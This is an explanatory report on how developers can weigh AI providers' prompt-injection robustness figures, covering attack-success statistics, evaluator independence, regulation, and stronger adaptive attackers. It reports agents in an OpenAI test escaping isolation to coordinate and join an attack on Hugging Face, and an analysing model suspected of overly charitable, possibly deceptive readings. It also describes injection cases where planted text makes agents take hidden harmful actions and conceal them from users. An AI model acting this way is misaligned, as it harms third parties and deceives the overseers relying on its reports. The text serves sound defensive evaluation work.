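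Even the effect of a setting can reverse. According to Anthropic, extended thinking had made earlier Claude models harder to hijack, so a developer might have switched it on for protection. But on the ART benchmark, extended thinking raised attackers' success rate against Opus 4.6 from 14.8% to 21.7% at 100 attempts. Anthropic couldn't find out why because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private. Anthropic saw no such reversal in its other tests of Opus 4.6.

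Safeguards change too, sometimes without a new model. In the browser tests of February 2026, attackers broke one of 389 scenarios against Opus 4.6 with the previous safeguards and three with the updated ones. With the update, they also broke two more scenarios against each of the two older models tested. These differences are small enough to be noise. The update also gave Anthropic a false-positive rate 15 times lower in production traffic, and many developers would gladly accept that trade-off. They would still need to know about the update, because the old figure no longer describes the system in use.

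A developer who chooses one model may sometimes get another. Anthropic describes a configuration of Opus 5 in which safety classifiers can make the system fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers the combined system safer overall, partly because Opus 4.8 is less capable. But without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was much easier to hijack in the browser than Opus 5, so developers who use that configuration need the injection results for both models.

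### How success grows with the number of attempts

The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, follows from the chance that all k attempts fail, which is (1 − p)^k.

Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 can be used to check this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an attack success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for 100. With p = 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is roughly right, but 99% for 100, which is far too high.

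As in CAISI's tests, most of the discrepancy probably arises because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose that attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios, and that each attempt in the others has a 7.5% chance of success. The average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7%, since 0.63 × 7.5% ≈ 4.7%, but the rate rises to 34% at ten attempts and 63% at 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Real scenarios surely don't divide this neatly, and other mixtures would fit these three rates equally well.

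When attempts are independent and k is greater than 1, variation between scenarios always makes the result lower than the formula's prediction. An attacker who learns from each failure raises the result again, so the formula isn't a safe upper limit.

The average can mislead a developer in either direction. In the simplified example, an agent that resembles the vulnerable scenarios faces a 7.5% risk per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts is almost certain to succeed. For an agent that resembles the other scenarios, even 4.7% is too high.

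Opus 4.6 had more serious weak spots in computer use. With extended thinking and safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 9.7% of the time on average, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 57.1% of scenarios. The percentages in that test fit a set of 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic gives for later versions, which would mean that attacks succeeded in eight of them. If the other six withstood all 200 attempts, the success rate in those eight must have averaged about 17%. At that rate, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within four attempts.

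The 63.0% for Opus 4.5, which The Decoder describes as the result for prompt injection, probably comes from a chart in Anthropic's card that combines indirect injection with direct injection and jailbreaks. The card has a separate chart for indirect injection. Three months later, after corrections to the grading, Anthropic reported results for indirect attacks alone, with 16.5% for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts. The 16.5% is more relevant to the email assistant, whose developer worries about the supplier's emails.

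The attempt budget in a system card counts tries against one scenario, but when a developer has many users, one planted text can reach many agents. On the IPI benchmark, Anthropic measured a 0.2% success rate for a single attempt against Opus 5. If that rate applied to a web page that 1,000 users' agents read once each, the page would hijack two of them on average, whether or not the outcomes were independent.

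### What zero successes can rule out

When no attack succeeds, the measured rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is p, then n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. With n = 129, this gives the 2.3% limit for the Opus 5 browser test. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer and is easier to do in one's head.

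It is safer to set n to the number of scenarios, 129, than to the number of attempts, 1,290, which would give a limit of 0.23%. Anthropic made ten attempts in each scenario, and because successful attacks cluster, ten failed attacks in one scenario are much weaker evidence than failed attacks in ten different scenarios.

The limit also applies only to attacks like those tried, and this caveat can matter far more than the statistics. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its computer-use attacker never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts per scenario and no safeguards. For 14 scenarios, the formula gives an upper limit of about 19%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that a stronger attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios against the same model, with the same thinking mode and attempt budget and again no safeguards.

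OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) also reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and it describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find more weaknesses. A figure near zero on a familiar benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model resists familiar attacks, but little evidence that it resists others.

### Questions to ask the provider

A developer can make a security statement much more useful by asking the provider seven questions about it. If the provider can't or won't answer one, the developer should assume the less favourable answer.

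1. Which version of the model did you test, and do my API calls reach that version? The answer should include the thinking setting and any fallback to another model.
2. Which surface did you test, with which tools and which system prompt? If my agent works through a graphical interface, a result from coding doesn't answer the question.
3. Who or what produced the attacks, and did the attacker revise them against this model? I also need to know whether the figure covers only indirect injection or includes jailbreaks.
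4. How many attempts did the attacker get per scenario? Measured results for one, ten and 100 attempts are much better than one result and a formula.
5. Which safeguards were on, and do they run on the API? If they do, how often do they block legitimate work? If they don't, what was the result without them?
6. What does the percentage count? "Eight of 14 scenarios" is clearer than "57.1%", and the success rate in the worst scenario would be more useful still.
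7. Who ran the test, who paid for it, and who decided whether to publish?

The last two questions matter for Gemini 4 Argon because the unit behind Google's 0.7% is unclear. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the model had a 2.3% probability of compromise across 15 different attacks, the lowest of any model tested, in tests that Gray Swan says it funded itself. The two figures may be consistent, since 15 attacks have more chances to succeed than one.

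## What makes an evaluation independent, and what obliges providers to allow one?

Gray Swan says it paid for its own tests of Gemini 4 Argon, which makes them look more independent than if Google had paid for them. But a provider can influence a test without paying for it. For example, a tester may need the provider's permission to try an unreleased model, and may get it only by agreeing to let the provider make cuts to the report before publication.

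### Five questions about a tester

Independence is a matter of degree, which a developer can judge by asking five questions.

- Who pays? A tester who hopes for another contract from the provider has a reason to be gentle, even if nobody asks for it.
- Who chooses the tests? Opus 4.6 did perfectly in coding and badly in computer use, so anyone who could choose between those two tests could largely choose the result.
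- What access does the tester have? With an ordinary API account, an outsider can measure how often attacks succeed, but usually can't tell which safeguard stopped the others or what the provider found in tests it never published.
- Who may hold back results? A right to remove trade secrets can also cover the finding itself, if the finding depends on how the model was trained.
- Can the provider train on the test? Once it has the attack texts, it can teach its next model to resist them. Customers benefit, but the next score on the same test reveals less about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

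The usual answers depend on who the tester is, although individual contracts differ.

| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Access | Who can hold back results | Can the provider train on the attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Provider | Provider | Weights, internal probes, unreleased models | Provider | Yes |
| Contractor | Provider | Provider and contractor | Whatever the contract grants | Usually the provider | Usually |
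| Developer, as customer | Developer | Developer | The finished agent and the API | Developer | Depends on the API terms |
| Body with no stake | Donors or taxpayers | The body | The public API, unless the provider grants more | The body, unless it signed an agreement to get more access | If the body shares them or the API terms allow it |

The developer also has a stake in the result, since a company about to launch an email assistant may not look very hard for problems that could delay the launch. But it is the only tester in the table that would normally attack the actual assistant, with its real tools and permissions.

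An evaluator with no stake in a provider often has to give up some independence to get better access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, accepts no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Yet when METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether criminals could retrain an open-weight model for dangerous purposes, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI also set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope. METR disclosed the agreement at the top of its review, so readers could at least take it into account.

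### Gray Swan's competition

Most of the figures on prompt injection that look independent come from Gray Swan's public contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it, and the institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios. Of the paper's 31 authors, 17 work for Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, all of which had models in the contest.

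This looks like a serious conflict of interest, but the design removed some of the opportunities to act on it. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, so nobody could easily favor a sponsor's model. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, ordinary code checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. All 13 models were vulnerable, and Amazon's ranked among the weaker ones even though Amazon had helped with the scenarios.

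An omitted scenario would be much harder to notice. A company that knows its model handles some kind of attack badly could steer the designers away from it, and the published results would not show it. There is no sign that this happened, but the concern would not arise in a contest without company designers.

Each participating company received all the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while the British and American institutes received all the attack data. The public got the test environments and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. None of those attacks worked on any closed model. Outsiders can ask Gray Swan for a result on the full benchmark, but they can't inspect the attacks in it.

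A company can reasonably use its share of the data to train its next model, so a provider that reports a low rate on the IPI benchmark should also say whether it trained on any contest attacks it received. Dziemian and colleagues plan to refresh the contest with new scenarios every quarter, which would make such training matter less.

In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou, a Gray Swan co-author, says that some contests also include unreleased models. Providers can then fix what participants find before customers use the models, but each provider decides whether to submit one.

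### Government institutes

The UK institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, are publicly funded and don't sell models. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

CAISI's hijacking tests show how much an institute can do when it chooses the tests itself. CAISI fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added injection tasks that its staff considered serious: running a program from an untrusted address, copying a user's files in bulk, and sending phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. Red-teamers from the UK institute helped develop the new attacks, and CAISI published its improvements to the code. The model was already publicly available, so a skilled outsider with an API account could have done much the same. An institute needs the provider's cooperation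 mainly to test unreleased models or to switch off safeguards and measure their individual effects.

Even these institutes are not complete outsiders. The UK institute sponsored Gray Swan's contest, helped design it and co-wrote the paper, and Tom's Hardware lists the institute among METR's funders. These ties don't give a provider control. But when a developer finds the same conclusion in a contest paper, an institute's report and a provider's system card, all three may be reporting results from the same set of attacks.

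### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, got much deeper access when they investigated an incident at OpenAI, and accepted tighter restrictions in return. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no outsider had hijacked the agents.

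According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits, mostly to have other agents read the transcripts.

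The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset.

METR at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR noted this limitation in its draft reports, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts selected with a simpler search. METR then picked 100 messages at random from the message board and checked whether the agents that wrote them were in its dataset. It concluded that the agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Evaluators who depend on data the provider selected should try to run a similar check.

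OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover, and both sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. Greenblatt (2026), the team member from Redwood, writes that the agreement left out how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. A customer would probably want to know first how well the safeguards worked.

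OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, except for the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated publicly that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is a useful compromise because readers who can't see the missing material still know whether the investigators object to its removal.

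METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and it admits that this affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. No contract mentions this pressure, but it will exist wherever investigators need an invitation, however honest they are.

The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse most of the material. Sol accounted for the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. METR found errors and overly charitable readings of the agents' behaviour in Sol's analysis, and could not rule out deliberate deception. An evaluator with no financial ties to a provider can therefore still depend on that provider's product for its evidence.

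A few weeks earlier, METR had said that a thorough investigation would need to run every model involved, obtain complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR got most of the transcripts and the interviews. It still calls the exercise an excellent precedent, which seems fair given how little access outsiders had before.

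### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive made a broader offer in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. They would check whether Anthropic follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models and their training processes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

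Both companies also endorsed the evaluators' freedom to publish, but two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought strict editorial control, as recently as 5 October. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* includes this account and the companies' replies. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

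Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. The six have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

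Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. So a developer who reads that an outside evaluator has reviewed a Claude model should check which tier the evaluator was in.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has set four requirements for evaluators: expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. Independence means holding no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. Faculty, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, doesn't seem to fully meet this requirement. It belongs to the consultancy Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each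 committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together. When that article was published, OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan.

Embedded evaluators with access to a provider's internal records could see whether it left unfavourable security tests unpublished, which no outside attacker can do. This would fit the role Amodei describes in his essay. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, he wants evaluators to check "nuts and bolts" such as whether safeguards work as the company claims. But the evaluators' main task is to assess the danger that advanced models pose to the public, and the announced terms don't commit them to checking an injection rate in a system card.

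Amodei now wants the law to require outside scrutiny. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists five principles for legislation. One is testing and auditing, and another is embedded evaluators. In an earlier essay, he had called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and a government agency with the power to block models, much as aircraft must pass inspection before they fly. According to The Decoder, he wanted tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An auditor could test all four without checking how the email assistant handles a hostile invoice.

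### The objections to outside testing

Companies worry most about confidentiality, because evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival, particularly if they work for several companies. Options under discussion in October included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, according to The Indian Express. Having staff watch would make it difficult to hold the private interviews METR has asked for, and the bar would shrink an already small profession. METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks better on both counts because the embedded team keeps its work from METR colleagues, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

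The confidentiality objection is fairly weak for injection tests. Testers, like attackers, can send an agent a hostile email without having the model's weights or training recipe. A provider could let outsiders switch its safeguards on and off through an API without revealing how they work.

Cost is a more serious obstacle for small testers. METR's six-day investigation used $400,000 in credits, and a university group can't afford projects that large. METR can partly because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But $400,000 is presumably the customer price rather than OpenAI's computing cost, so free access could cost providers less than the list price suggests. Contests can be much cheaper. Gray Swan's offered $40,000 in prizes, though that figure excludes staff and computing.

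Few people can do this work well, which also matters when choosing testers. In the Gray Swan contest, a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. Four people each supplied a family of attacks that worked, with only small changes, across several models and scenarios. This is a good argument for open contests, because a provider that picks its own testers may not know who the most skilled attackers are.

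Finally, attacks can leak, and a collection of thousands of working ones is worth stealing. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes that no sensitive information got out. Evaluators can reduce the risk by publishing success rates and descriptions of the attacks while giving the exact texts only to the provider, which is roughly what Gray Swan does. Other researchers then can't repeat the test, so an evaluator should let at least one other independent body hold the full set.

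Researchers who test a model without an invitation risk having the provider suspend their accounts or accuse them of breaching its terms, because an attack made in good faith looks just like a real one. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of service of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI and found that their strictness varied substantially. A study that one company tolerates may therefore break another's rules. One remedy is a safe harbour, in which the provider promises not to sue or suspend researchers who follow agreed rules, such as leaving real users' data alone and reporting flaws before publishing them.

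### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to test. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to find and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks with a large-scale effect on the EU market or society. The article doesn't require an outsider to run the tests.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release. Signatories may not train on those evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith. These terms amount to a limited safe harbour, and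 they address the problem of training on evaluators' tests better than any of the arrangements above. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

The code names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks aided by a model; and harmful manipulation of people. An attack in which a supplier tricks one firm's assistant into forwarding bank statements doesn't fit any of them. Hijacking could become a systemic risk if a single attack worked on millions of agents, but the code would not require the provider to test an ordinary customer's configuration.

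Two other parts of the Act bear more directly on developers. Article 53 entitles companies that build on a general-purpose model to documentation of its capabilities and limitations, although the required minimum doesn't include attack success rates. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use or output by exploiting weaknesses, which covers prompt injection. A tool that ranks job applicants would usually count as high-risk, but an invoice assistant normally wouldn't. The high-risk requirements don't apply yet, and will fall mainly on whoever puts the finished system on the market. The developer of a hiring agent will therefore have to show that the agent is secure, and can't simply pass on the model provider's assurance.

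American state laws also focus on disasters. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. The Decoder groups it with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. An audit under such a law would mostly check whether a company follows its own plan for severe risks, so it is unlikely to measure how often prompt injections succeed against a developer's kind of agent.

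Two California bills concern evaluators. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certified companies would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Certification was optional, and whether it covered hijacking would have depended on each organisation's standards. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would have let the public report misconduct. This would have made auditors easier to trust, but it would not have obliged providers to let them test for prompt injection.

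The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to Amodei, it also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Even if an auditor found a company's internal controls in good order, that finding would not show how often its model follows instructions in a stranger's email.

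So none of these laws and agreements obliges a provider to let an outsider test how easily an ordinary customer's agent can be hijacked. If the supplier's email does hijack the developer's agent, the developer would have to rely on the contract or the rules on advertising.

### What a provider's statement is worth in a dispute

A system card is usually not part of the contract. Under typical commercial API terms, the provider supplies the service "as is", excludes any warranty not spelled out in the terms, and caps its liability, and the written agreement replaces all other statements. Under such terms, the developer of the email assistant would struggle to recover a loss by citing a 2.0% attack success rate from a system card. The figure might also be accurate, since a 2.0% rate means that some attacks succeed.

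Some contracts promise that the service will match its documentation. The developer should check whether "documentation" includes the system card, because the term may mean only the technical instructions for using the API.

Consumer protection law can apply to statements made outside the contract. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Commission expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although the detector was only 53% accurate on general content in tests. A provider that invented an attack success rate would risk similar action. A claim such as "significantly more robust" is harder to challenge, since almost any measured improvement might support it.

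SB 53 also forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the rule doesn't cover claims about ordinary prompt injection rates. Only the Commission can enforce Section 5, so a developer who lost money would have to rely on other laws, such as those on misrepresentation.

A large customer can try to negotiate a warranty. It would have to specify the exact test conditions, because otherwise the provider could meet it with whichever test gave the lowest figure. A small developer who accepts the standard terms online has almost no chance of getting a warranty.

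## What have tests by outsiders and stronger attackers found?

Several outside groups have attacked providers' models on a large scale. Their results mostly support providers' claims about which models are harder to hijack, but give much less support to the idea that any model is safe from hijacking.

### What the public competition measured

Gray Swan's contest, which some of the tested companies sponsored, ran for three weeks and included 41 scenarios: 18 for tool use, 15 for coding and eight for computer use. Dziemian and colleagues, who published the results in March 2026, report that 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts against 13 models succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

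Participants could read the whole conversation the agent was working from, and they knew exactly which action they had to provoke. A real attacker, such as the roofing supplier, would have to guess both. But each participant controlled only a fixed part of one email, file or web page, and the agent responded for only one turn, so nobody could follow up one planted message with another.

Because of those advantages, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. That claim is too strong if it refers to the 0.5% rate. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

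In most of the contest's scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and also write a final reply that gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a planted message gets the agent to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A language model scored the reply.

This requirement lowers the published rates, by more for some models than for others. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only about 24% passed, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times the published rate. If the email assistant has already sent the bank statements, a reply that admits it does little to help the manager. A developer whose agent can take irreversible actions should therefore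 use the rate of harmful actions, whether or not the reply passed the check.

Attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.8% of attempts), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). Opus 4.5 was an exception, with a higher rate in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%). The lower overall rate in coding than in computer use agrees with Anthropic's own finding that its models are harder to hijack in coding than through a graphical interface. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, which were based on real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely. If so, the advantage could shrink in a coding agent that works in an unusual way.

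### How attacks carry over to other models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5.

So a strong model can look very safe when tested with attacks on weaker ones. This set consisted mostly of attacks on weaker models, and only 2.5% of the set worked against Opus 4.5. Gray Swan's way of choosing attacks for its benchmarks reduces but doesn't remove this problem.

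One family of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who finds a text like this doesn't need to start again for each target. But many attacks failed when replayed against the model they had originally broken. For the more robust Claude and GPT models, about half or more worked again. A tester who tries each attack only once will therefore miss some that work.

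*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US institute that helped to analyse the data, argues that such contests can help customers compare the risks of different models. Choosing the most capable model doesn't reliably reduce the risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both scored around 85% on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between capability and attack success was weak and could easily have been due to chance.

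The contest confirmed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.5 resisted injection better than its rivals at the time. Buyers can't use it to choose a model now, because newer versions have replaced the main models it tested. The replay showed how quickly the ranking can change, with the contest attacks working 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against Gemini 3 Pro.

### What happens when the attacker improves

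By autumn 2026, the contest attacks were too weak to challenge the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Google DeepMind, reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models let through fewer than 1% of these attacks. The 0.7% that Google gives for Gemini 4 Argon probably comes from attacks of this kind. To find out whether such low rates meant that prompt injection was solved, Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger attacker and used it on Google's own models.

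They wrote 100 tool-use scenarios with Gemini's help. In each, the attacker had to make the agent call a tool unrelated to the user's request. For example, the user asks for a chemistry lesson with a tutor, and the attacker plants text in the booking system's response to get the agent to record a blood pressure reading. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments.

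Kurakin and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker harmless goals, such as recording a blood pressure reading. A model that refuses to email passwords to a stranger may do so because the action is dangerous, rather than because the instruction came from the wrong person. With harmless goals, the test measures only whether the model follows instructions from someone who has no right to give them. The results still matter for security because an attacker could combine several harmless steps to cause harm.

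The attacker was a group of 16 agents that all ran on one language model, worked in parallel and shared notes on what had succeeded. Together they could try up to 320 texts per scenario. Kurakin and colleagues switched off all the defences outside the Gemini models and hid the target's reasoning from the attacker. They then changed the attacking agents' model.

The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt.

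| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

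Two older Flash models also failed to break Argon in any scenario. If Google had stopped there, it could truthfully have reported that three automated attackers, each with 150 attempts per scenario, had never broken Argon. The formula for zero successes would have put the upper limit on the share of scenarios broken at about 3%. When Argon itself attacked the same target with the same settings, it broke 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% with the full budget.

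A separate set of runs gave slightly different results for the weaker attackers. Argon resisted Gemini 3.8 Flash 99.1% of the time, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 about 97% of the time each. For another pairing, Gemini 3.8 Flash against 3.6 Flash, the report gives 11% in one place and 17% in another. Differences of a few points therefore don't mean much, but the fall from about 100% to 66% is far too large to be noise.

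Even 66% may be too optimistic, because the attacker in the main tests couldn't use what it learned in one scenario in the next. When Kurakin and colleagues let it do so against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the target's resistance within 150 attempts fell from 34% to 5%. They don't report the same experiment with Argon as the target. Showing the attacker the target's reasoning also made attacks more successful. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Argon's resistance dropped from 100% to 92%, which is a reason not to display an agent's reasoning to potential attackers.

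Kurakin and colleagues think that models with more general hacking skill are also stronger attackers. That is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They compare five attacking models. Argon did best, and the other four all did almost equally badly despite large differences in their hacking scores, so the pattern depends mostly on one model.

The results also don't mean that attackers can hijack a third of real agents built on Argon, because a real attacker would rarely get to try 320 texts and receive a score for each, and many developers run some defences outside the model. In a smaller experiment, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's public service with its defences on, using 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. GLM-5.3, acting as the attacker, succeeded in six of them within 25 attempts. In the main tests, it had succeeded in about 90% of scenarios against the same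 target. The defences, the goals and the number of attempts all changed, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the lower success rate.

Google was testing its own model, and an outsider couldn't fully repeat the test because Google switched off safeguards that customers can't. But the finding is more credible because it runs against Google's commercial interest. The test also supports part of what Google had claimed, since Argon was far more resistant than anything else in it, although it included no Claude or GPT models. Still, the test shows that more is left to fix than a rate of 0.7% could suggest to a developer. Kurakin and colleagues themselves conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on hardening the model.

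### Governments and open-weight models

The bottom three models in the table are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them without the provider's safeguards. Government testers found similar weaknesses in earlier open-weight models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on frontier American models to follow planted malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

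The individual rates are more useful than this ratio. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that attackers got DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases, but GPT-5 in none. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* puts the rate of attempts to steal two-factor login codes at 37% for DeepSeek R1 and 4% for the American models.

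CAISI's parent department had an interest in the outcome. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary as concluding that American AI "dominates", and the evaluation was part of a government plan that calls for tests of Chinese models in particular. This is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and Gray Swan's contest provides some. Its participants, who didn't know which model they were attacking, broke DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario that included it.

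In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model did better. The test used a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, much like the email assistant's. CAISI used separate practice scenarios to choose the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each model, goal and location. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated attacker that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one goal and one location, with five runs, which is presumably why CAISI writes that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

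The American models had their providers' safeguards on during these tests, while the open-weight models had none added. The tests therefore fairly compare what a customer gets by default, but they are weaker evidence about the models themselves. A developer who adds safeguards to GLM-5.2 might close some of the gap.

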